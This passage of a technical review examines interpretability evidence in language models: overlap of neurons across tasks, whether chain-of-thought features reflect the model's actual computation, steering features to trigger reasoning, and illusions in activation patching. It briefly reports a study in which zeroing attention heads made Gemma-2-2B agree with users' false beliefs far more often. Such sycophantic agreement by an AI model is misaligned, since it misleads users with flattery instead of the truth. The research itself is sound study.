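| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
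| physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell on average by 25.9% within domains and by 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons, and weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain average to 19.1%. The contrast is still large, and it is well controlled because both conditions ablate the same number of neurons, all of which matter for some task.

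Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials, so the neurons might be responding to subject matter. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. This counts against the vocabulary explanation, though GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models and differs from them in many other ways. In further checks, overlap was still related to the type of task after allowing for similar wording.

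### When the shared features are not the ones that pick the answer

A unit that recurs in every example may represent something about the task's format. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a clear case among sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. On the task with Mary and John, 256 features appeared in the top sets of at least half of the examples, and zeroing all of them left accuracy at 1.00.

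The researchers then zeroed each example's own top 10% of features. The log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

This makes sense, because the template stays the same and the right name changes. However, each example's own set contained at least 1,000 features, about four times as many as the shared set, and the researchers had chosen them for their estimated effect on that prompt. Some of the damage may come from removing so many features at once. Ablating a random set of equal size, drawn from the features active on the same prompt, would have helped separate the two explanations.

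The result for the shared features doesn't have this problem. These features recurred across examples, but the model could perform this task without them. The same was true of the neurons that recurred across the Mary and John examples.

### Features shared by direct and written-out answers

A chain of thought may describe how the model reaches its answer, or it may be a plausible story about an answer the model would have given anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for evidence by comparing two runs on the same question. The model answers immediately in the direct run and writes out its reasoning first in the chain-of-thought run. They tested five models on mathematics, logic and science questions, using only those on which both runs gave the same answer.

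At a given layer, they took the residual stream at the position where the model commits to its answer, in both the direct run and the chain-of-thought run, and passed it through the same sparse autoencoder. They then compared the active features in three ways. Suppose four features have strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0 in the direct run and 4, 0, 1 and 3 in the chain-of-thought run.

- The Jaccard index considers only which features are active. Two are active in both runs and four in at least one, so it is 0.5.
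- Cosine similarity also considers their strengths. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives 17 / (4.58 × 5.10), or 0.73.
- Recall takes the features active in the direct run and divides their total strength in the chain-of-thought run by their total strength in the direct run. Here it is 5/7, or 0.71.

For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions, the averages were 0.61, 0.91 and 0.86. The two runs look alike by any of these measures.

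To find out whether the shared features matter, Wang and colleagues subtracted them from the residual stream in the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the original residual stream and $r'$ is the same stream without the shared features. The average fall for Llama on the logic questions was only 0.145, despite the high overlap.

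Within each model and dataset, overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. The researchers split the cases at the median cosine similarity and at the median $\Delta p$. Among cases with high similarity, 54% also had a large effect, compared with about 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio of the observed share to the expected share, called the lift, averaged 1.08. The Jaccard index predicted no better, with rank correlations between 0 and about 0.2. In a few settings, there was little variation in $\Delta p$ to predict. For example, Qwen3-8B's median $\Delta p$ on easy science questions was 1.00, so at least half of the cases were at the maximum.

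### How good were the controls?

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to check whether the shared features mattered more than others. They removed random features that were active in only one of the runs, in some cases matching the total size of the change to the residual stream. They also removed an equal number of the strongest features from the direct run. To test sufficiency, they replaced the whole residual stream at the answer position with only the part built from the shared features, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Recovery is 0 if the probability is the same as when that position is set to zero, and 1 if it returns completely.

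The table gives results for easy science questions, averaged over layers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active in both runs | 13.5 | 52.8 | 51.1 |
| Features active only in the direct run | 5.2 | 32.5 | 48.9 |
| Fall in probability, shared features removed | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Fall, random direct-only features removed | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fall, strongest features removed | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
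| Recovery, shared features kept | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Recovery, random features kept | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In Gemma and Qwen, removing the shared features did far more damage than removing random ones. The shared features also restored the answer, while an equal number of random features did not. At the layers tested, the shared features are necessary for most of the answer's probability and sufficient to restore it, as long as later layers and other token positions work normally.

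The results for Llama are much weaker. The control was supposed to remove as many features as the main ablation, but Llama had about 13 shared features and only 5 that were active in the direct run alone. Removing just those 5 still caused more than half as large a fall. The sufficiency control drew 13 or 14 random features from the roughly 19 active in the direct run, so most would have been shared features anyway. These random features restored 92% of the lost probability, so there is little evidence that the shared ones were special.

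Magnitude is harder to rule out in all three models. Removing the strongest features did almost exactly as much damage as removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the shared features are nearly as potent as any set of that size. But if the shared features are mostly the strongest ones, their strength may explain the effect, rather than any link to the chain of thought. The control that matched the size of the change was meant to exclude this, but it too could draw only on direct-only features, so a match would have been hard to find when those were few or weak.

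Some shared features may also reflect the multiple-choice format. When the researchers left out features that appeared in more than 90% of questions, $\Delta p$ was unchanged in both Qwen models but fell by 70% in Llama on the logic questions. To check for features that represent the answer's letter, they also left out those that respond to "A", "B", "C" or "D" alone, which made almost no difference. However, the features that respond when the model reads "B" may differ from those that prepare it to write "B", and two runs about to give the same answer would probably share the second kind.

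Using $\Delta p$, Wang and colleagues found that features present after the chain is complete also support the answer when there is no chain. They present $\Delta p$ as a measure of whether the written reasoning is faithful to the model's computation, but this finding is narrower. They didn't test whether any written step produced those features.

### Heads that matter for one task and not the other

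The sycophancy study also shows that heads can rank near the top for two tasks when the model needs them for only one. When Pandey set the heads shared by the two rankings to zero in Gemma-2-2B, the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, so these heads had been reducing that agreement. Accuracy at judging isolated factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

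In the 70-billion-parameter models, copying the shared heads' clean activations into a corrupted run restored the clean behaviour, while copying those of random heads restored almost nothing, even when the heads were matched for output size. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages didn't show that the model needed them. Pandey concludes that the heads are sufficient but not uniquely necessary, because large models spread the work over more parts. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, though a joint ablation would test it more directly.

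Two tasks can also share heads that carry different information for each. Pandey compared factual claims with matters of opinion, where no answer is correct. Many of the same heads ranked highly for both, but the directions they wrote in for one were nearly perpendicular to those for the other, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. A head can write in many directions, so finding the same head in two circuits is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than finding the same direction.

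### What high and low overlap each support

If overlap is high and exceeds a null model matched for layer and type, it supports the claim that the scoring method picks out many of the same units for both tasks. Those units are good candidates for a shared mechanism. If the overlap is also higher than between unrelated tasks, the units are less likely to be ones the model uses for everything. Overlap can't show that the model needs them for either task, or that they are enough to produce either answer. Naganna and colleagues, for instance, used overlap only to choose their arithmetic neurons, and relied on knockout, keep-only and patching tests for their causal claims.

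Low overlap supports even less, because it depends heavily on how the researcher chose the units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the component circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that the main method found for different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the scoring method does not change how a model adds, so low overlap cannot prove that two mechanisms are different. A strict cutoff can also separate units that differ very little, when one ranks just inside the top 10% and the other just outside.

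To test whether two tasks share a mechanism, an experimenter can separately ablate the shared units, the units found only for the first task, and the units found only for the second, measuring performance on both tasks each time. The same paper applies this test to components that appeared in every example. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage. The exception was addition. Ablating the components found only for addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on sums and 25% on the other tasks, so in this case the most informative components were outside the overlap.

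## Can turning on a feature make a model reason?

Steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, tests whether a feature is sufficient for reasoning. Several studies report that turning on one or a few features makes a model write out its reasoning or reason better. These features may carry out part of the reasoning, or they may only trigger a written chain of thought in which the model does the reasoning.

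### One feature at the first token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that could make a model reason in six models. They gave each model 1,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K under two prompts, a direct prompt that asked for the answer without explanations and one that asked the model to think step by step. At the first generated token, they passed the residual stream from one middle-to-late layer through a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the prompts.

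This ranking shows only correlation. The researchers therefore turned on each leading feature separately in direct runs and kept those that consistently helped. To turn on feature $k$, they computed

$$\tilde{a}_k = a_k + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}|a_k|, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \left(\hat{h}_{\text{steered}} - \hat{h}\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is the feature's raw value inside the autoencoder and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream $h$ as $\hat{h}$ before the push and as $\hat{h}_{\text{steered}}$ after it. Adding only the difference between these reconstructions keeps most of the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the model.

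They steered only at the first generated token. They used one feature in each of the two Llama models, five in each Qwen3 model, and ten in each Gemma model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the steering strength was 15 times the feature's average size. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K problems and average output length in tokens.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
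|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the feature once, at one token, produced 89% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with about a third of the text. Steering random features in the same model averaged 26.1% accuracy and 29 tokens, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in any random direction. Adding the average difference between the two prompts' activations also raised accuracy, to 68.4%, so the feature isn't the only direction that works in this model. The same addition did nothing in Qwen3-4B.

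Every gain in the table came with a longer answer. None of them shows that the model got better at silent reasoning.

Steering didn't help Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; its accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.2%. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, but a limit on answer length may be a better explanation. With chain-of-thought prompts, the Qwen3 models wrote about 510 tokens per question with hardly any variation and scored below the 25% expected from guessing, as if most answers had been cut off before reaching a conclusion. A Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 3,500 tokens per GPQA answer. Steering raised that model's accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached with chain-of-thought prompting.

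### Starting to reason and carrying it out

In one illustrative case, the most likely first tokens from Llama-3.1-8B without steering were symbols and numbers such as "$" and "16". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", a common start to a worked solution. An explanation is likely to follow "Let", and writing out the steps may be what leads the model to an answer. The feature may have contributed nothing to the arithmetic. If so, turning it on is enough to start reasoning only in a model that can already reason.

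Other results from the study fit this reading. The single feature had a large effect at the first token, but the effect fell sharply if the researchers waited even one token. The feature was also more active under chain-of-thought prompts than direct ones, though the correlation was only 0.14. Within either kind of prompt, its activation barely correlated with whether the answer was right. He and colleagues therefore describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not a measure of how well it reasons.

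They also argue that the feature reflects reasoning and not just its format. To test this, they asked the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without calculating anything. The feature was less active under this prompt than under the direct prompt, whereas prompts such as "Think carefully" activated it strongly. This suggests that the feature doesn't respond to just any step-by-step wording. But the test doesn't rule out that the feature mainly makes the model begin with "Let", because an answer to the restatement prompt would more naturally begin with "First".

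Researchers could test whether the word "Let" alone explains the effect by writing it for the model, without steering, and having the model continue. If accuracy rose as much as it did with steering, the word alone would account for the gain. If steering did better, the feature would be having some further effect, which is possible because later tokens can still attend to the position where the researchers steered. He et al. cite earlier work by Wang and Zhou (2024) that elicited written reasoning by changing only how the software picks tokens, so editing an activation isn't always necessary.

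### Suppressing the features

In the opposite test, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B chain-of-thought prompts and subtracted the contributions of 25 candidate features from the residual stream. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, and the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. On a logic task, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%. On GPQA, accuracy rose slightly, from 18.8% to 21.7%.

These falls look like strong evidence of necessity, but they don't fit the idea of a trigger very well. If the features only started written reasoning, suppressing them should have led to short answers and the 34.5% the model scored on GSM8K with the direct prompt. Instead, the model wrote at length and scored much lower. On the logic task, it also scored below the 83.2% it got with the direct prompt. The features may support reasoning after it starts, or subtracting them may have damaged the model more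 generally. He and colleagues didn't suppress random features for comparison, so it's hard to tell which.

The two tests also used different interventions. Steering used five features at one token, while suppression used 25 throughout the prompt and the answer. Together, the tests don't show that any one feature is both sufficient and necessary.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, report similar disruption in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. While the model wrote its chain of thought, they suppressed the three features with the greatest total activation. Mathematical notation and the formatting of final answers deteriorated, and suppressing one of the features made the model write longer, more repetitive text. Highly active features may have many functions, so the disruption doesn't show that their main role is reasoning.

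### Transferring activations without the written steps

If a feature carries out some of the reasoning, turning it on might help even when the model writes no steps. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, using two Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They ran each GSM8K problem once on its own and once after three worked examples. They then copied feature values from the second run into the first, at the last token of the prompt in layer 2, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed when the model wrote no steps before it.

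In the larger model, copying the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually raised the log-probability. In one setting, copying just two raised it by more than 3.2, which in natural logarithms is about a 25-fold increase in probability. In the smaller model, the same procedure did not reliably help and often hurt.

But in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. That is possible, but the result also means the experiment didn't identify a small set of reasoning features. The copied activations may have carried information about the worked examples, such as the form an answer should take. A higher log-probability doesn't mean the model would have given the right answer.

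### Steering a base model throughout its answer

Steering a model once, at the start, can't show whether steering would help with later steps. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered repeatedly. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with "thinking" models made from them by further training. Some of the thinking models had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and others by distillation, in which a model imitates another model's solutions.

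The researchers first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from each thinking model's reasoning. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector for the base model. They ran both models on the same text, found where the models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to steer.

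The base model writes the answer to a new problem while the thinking model runs alongside it. If the two models predict different next tokens, the software uses the thinking model's activations to choose a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed:

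$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{steered base}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{thinking}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}$$

In the largest pair of base and thinking models where the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, steering raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. On harder problems from MATH500, steering raised it from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8%. Across four such pairs and three sets of problems, steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the two models, though it was applied to only 5–12% of tokens. For distilled models, the paper reports that steering closed an average of 11% of the gap. However, its individual results average about 8.5% for the four purely distilled pairs, and the average reaches 11% only when a fifth pair that combined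 both kinds of training is included.

The controls, run on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, are good:

| What the researchers changed | Recovery, 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter pairs |
|---|---|
| nothing | about 77% in both |
| random category at each steered token | 20–28% |
| random vectors of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| random positions | −8% and 28% |

So the learned vectors, the choice of category and the timing all matter. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary skills and that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use those skills.

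The thinking model's role in the procedure weakens this conclusion. Steering happens exactly where the two models disagree, and a disagreement may signal that the base model is about to make a mistake. The thinking model shows where a correction is needed and what kind of step to take, although it doesn't write the correction. The vectors are therefore sufficient to close most of the gap only when a stronger model determines when to apply them.

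The low recovery for distilled models is weaker evidence. These models may have learned skills that the base model lacks, as the paper proposes, but the training procedure may also have failed to find vectors that would have worked, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Steering across languages

Song and colleagues steered models that were already writing a chain of thought, but in a language they reasoned less well in. They began with problems that a model solved in English but failed in another language, such as Korean. They recorded the most active feature at each token and kept the features that appeared in the English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones. Of these, they discarded the more common half, which might reflect general writing habits, and the rarest tenth. They then steered with the remaining features at every generated token, in proportion to how much more active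 each feature was in correct English solutions than in correct Korean ones.

Suppressing the features in English gave modest evidence of necessity. The table shows the steering results for Gemma-2-9B on the same 311 mathematics problems. Steering tests both sufficiency and specificity, which requires that other features don't have the same effect.

| Steering | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
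| none | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| selected features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| random features, equal in number | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| most common features | 46.0% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| selected features, direction reversed | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |

The gains are 3 more correct answers in Thai, 10 in Korean and 11 in Vietnamese. The Korean gain passes the test of specificity, but the Vietnamese gain fails it because random features helped slightly more than the selected ones. The Thai gain is too small to support a strong conclusion. The researchers used correct and incorrect benchmark answers to choose the features, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

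Of the 28 features selected for Korean mathematics, 25 were active in both languages, though often more weakly in Korean. Song and colleagues interpret some of them as shared concepts, such as quantity and rate. But the tokens that activated them most included "per", "/" and "make", so these features could instead be detecting particular words and symbols common in mathematics.

### What activates a "reasoning feature"?

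Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They counted a feature as a reasoning feature only if it was active on reasoning, stayed active when the reasoning was reworded, and stayed inactive on other text that merely contained typical reasoning phrases.

They compared features' activations on written reasoning and on ordinary web text, and selected the 100 features with the largest standardised differences. They repeated this in 22 configurations that varied the model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method. Then they inserted some of the tokens that most activated each feature into the web text, typically three per 64-token passage.

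Inserting the tokens increased the activation of 45–90% of the candidate features in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% across all 22. These figures count increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature's score came from the most effective of eight ways of inserting the tokens. With a stricter cutoff of 0.8 standard deviations, the range for the main configurations falls to 23–66%, which is still a large share for features that are supposed to track reasoning.

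For the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It guessed what a feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and reworded reasoning text to keep the feature inactive. This produced counterexamples for all 248 features tested in the main configurations. One feature was active on a description of wrapping plates separately before a move but inactive on a reworded calculation of the time between ten-thirty and noon.

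Some of these counterexamples are debatable. Planning how to pack plates could count as simple reasoning, and some of the reworded passages read like summaries that leave out the intermediate steps. The results still show that the features depend heavily on wording.

### Why sparsity might favour catchphrases

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose every piece of written reasoning contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", while the reasoning itself varies between examples. In their simplified model, the cue has strength $a$ along one direction in activation space. The varying part has an average total energy (the sum of squared strengths) of $b^2$, spread evenly over $n$ other directions.

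A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct the activation while using as little feature strength as possible. If $\lambda$ is the penalty on each unit of strength, the best solution in this model reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The average energy that survives from the varying part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

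For example, if $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.75. The varying part has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.25, so at most 1.4% of its energy remains. The autoencoder keeps the cue and loses almost all the variation, even though both started with the same energy.

The theorem makes it plausible that reasoning features track catchphrases, but doesn't prove it. It assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions. If some reasoning operation had a stable direction of its own, the same penalty would preserve it. The researchers present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and they don't rule out that many features represent reasoning together.

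### Where the findings conflict

The steering study and the counterexample study seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they mostly tested different claims.

| | He and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features by | contrasting two prompts, then testing their effects | contrasting reasoning with web text |
| Main intervention | turn on the feature | change the text that the model reads |
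| Main measurement | accuracy and length of the answer | activation of the feature |
| Claim tested | what the feature causes | what activates the feature |

A feature that responds to phrases like "Let's break down", even when no reasoning is present, could still make a model start reasoning when an experimenter turns it on. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that steering a feature that represents a cue word can make the model write that word, and that more reflective text may follow even if the feature doesn't represent reflection. The shift to "Let" in Llama-3.1-8B is what we would expect if the steered feature represented a cue word.

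The two papers' steering results also seem to contradict each other. Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma-3-12B, and none improved accuracy on GPQA or on a set of competition mathematics problems. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, and one feature lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. But the model already had a chain-of-thought prompt, so a feature that triggers reasoning could add little. In the other study, steering under chain-of-thought prompts also added little in most cases. On GSM8K, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.1% and left Gemma-3-12B's almost unchanged.

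The disagreement is over interpretation. He and colleagues conclude from one formatting test in one model that their features are specific to reasoning computation, not surface formatting. Ma and colleagues found that features that looked specific to reasoning failed more demanding tests of the same kind. However, they chose their features differently, so their results don't show that the Llama feature would also fail.

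Researchers could settle much of this by running each test on the features from the other. They could insert phrases into ordinary text to see which ones activate the Llama feature, and reword reasoning text to see whether the feature stays active. They could also steer the features that failed the counterexample test at the first token of a direct answer. If those features raised accuracy as much as the Llama feature did, a feature could start reasoning without representing it.

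## Does a sufficient activation reveal the model's usual mechanism?

Turning on a feature can start written reasoning even if the feature takes no part in the reasoning. Similarly, an experimenter can patch an activation, get the expected answer, and still be wrong about how the model normally produces it. The patched activation may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Other activations may work equally well, or the activation may restore the answer on its own prompt but carry no computation to another prompt. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns silent computation.

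### An edit can open an unused route

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a sentence names Mary first or John first. Copying a whole activation vector is a coarse test, so the researcher copies only the amount along one direction $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run being edited, $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation in the other run, and $v$ has length 1. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this edit can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

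An example with two directions shows how. The activation's component along direction $d$ is +1 when Mary comes first and −1 when John does, but nothing later in the model uses it. The component along direction $e$ affects the answer, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. A researcher copies the component along $v = (d+e)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run where John comes first into a run where Mary does. This component is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the first run and $+1/\sqrt{2}$ in the second, so the edit adds $-\sqrt{2}\,v$, which subtracts 1 from the components along both $d$ and $e$.

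| What the researcher copies | $d$ after the edit | $e$ after the edit | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +1 | 0 | none |
| $d$ | −1 | 0 | none |
| $e$ | +1 | 0 | none |
| the whole vector | −1 | 0 | none |
| $(d+e)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | −1 | changes it |
| $(d-e)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | +1 | pushes it the other way |

The difference in $d$ between the runs determines the size of the edit, and $e$ produces the effect. The original run never used this route, because $e$ was 0.

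Makelov and colleagues reported a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until copying along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction for the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8 and another for the residual stream after that layer. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on later computation. These disconnected directions correspond to $d$.

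An edit succeeds here if it makes the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's margin over the wrong one, where 100% means the margin is gone.

| What the researchers copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
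| the disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP block, copying the activation along the learned direction removed nearly half of the margin, but copying all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so for the second check they removed the part that the three name-mover heads don't use to compute where to attend. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist in a block that has learned nothing about names.

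An unused route may also explain why researchers can change a fact by editing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a common method of editing weights has nearly the same effect as an edit along one direction of MLP neurons. The edited layer may therefore supply a new route to the answer without ever having stored the old fact.

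### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and defend DAS, which members of their group developed.

Their main technical objection uses a toy network from the original paper. The network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$, $h_3 = x$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction and copied the activation along the remaining part from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ seems to fail the test even though it carries the signal.

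That result depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Removing part of a direction leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues used it at that length. Makelov and colleagues copy along the direction it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes.

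The illusory direction $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ does too, because what remains of it points the same way. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network. It does work in the example with $d$ and $e$, where removing $d$ leaves only $e$, which is 0 in both runs. GPT-2 is closer to that example, since the signal $h_3$ represents travels through the residual stream, outside the MLP block.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect too small to matter, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. They point out that an edit can halve a margin by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The measure can mislead in this way when margins are small, but the average margin here was about 3.5. At that margin, an edit of average strength cuts the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to about 6:1.

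A stronger objection applies to a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL swap one fact for another, such as "Rome" for "Paris". They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so each may only make the model produce the other prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because they tested that direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

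The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, their direction changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons. The groups disagree about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP block might instead contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel, like the last two rows of the first table, since this would also fit the data. They think this unlikely, because the directions exist even with random weights and because similar cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP block between two communicating parts. Their reading is more convincing as an account of what the model normally does, though the distinction may not matter to someone who only wants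 to control the answer.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a measurement that doesn't depend on the label. They compare the effect of copying a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state requires no training. They prove that if the state splits into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds roughly in proportion to the changes. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the first table, the last two edits change $e$ by −1 and +1, which add up to 0, the effect of copying the whole vector.

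How much more a learned direction changes the output than the whole state does depends largely on how researchers trained the direction. DAS usually rewards any further increase in the target answer's probability, so it favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as changing the prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about whether film reviews are positive or negative, copying along the learned direction moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

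Inside the network, the usual training also found directions that changed the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These changes were mostly small and came largely from altering where later attention heads attended. But the comparison doesn't discredit every learned direction, since when Tanyel and Ayvaz rechecked a published map of how Pythia-1b processes negation, their results supported the path that the earlier researchers had inferred.

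By this standard, even copying the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 slightly overstates the direction's role, since it reduced the margin by 140.7%, while copying the whole state reduced it by 123.6%. The whole-state comparison can also miss parts that the model uses, because copying two parts together shows no effect if they normally cancel.

Another warning sign is an activation unlike any that the model normally produces, such as $e = -1$ in the example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create such activations. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others activate hidden pathways, which can produce the expected behaviour or change other, untested behaviour. An unusual activation therefore justifies more checks but does not refute the proposed mechanism. *Right Answer,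 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test such checks. The researchers add pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts to real models, so they know which edits succeed only by using an added pathway.

### More than one circuit can be enough

Even when an edit uses a normal route, many other edits might also have worked. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates and found an average of 535.8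 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and then looking for neurons that responded to patching as those gates should. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

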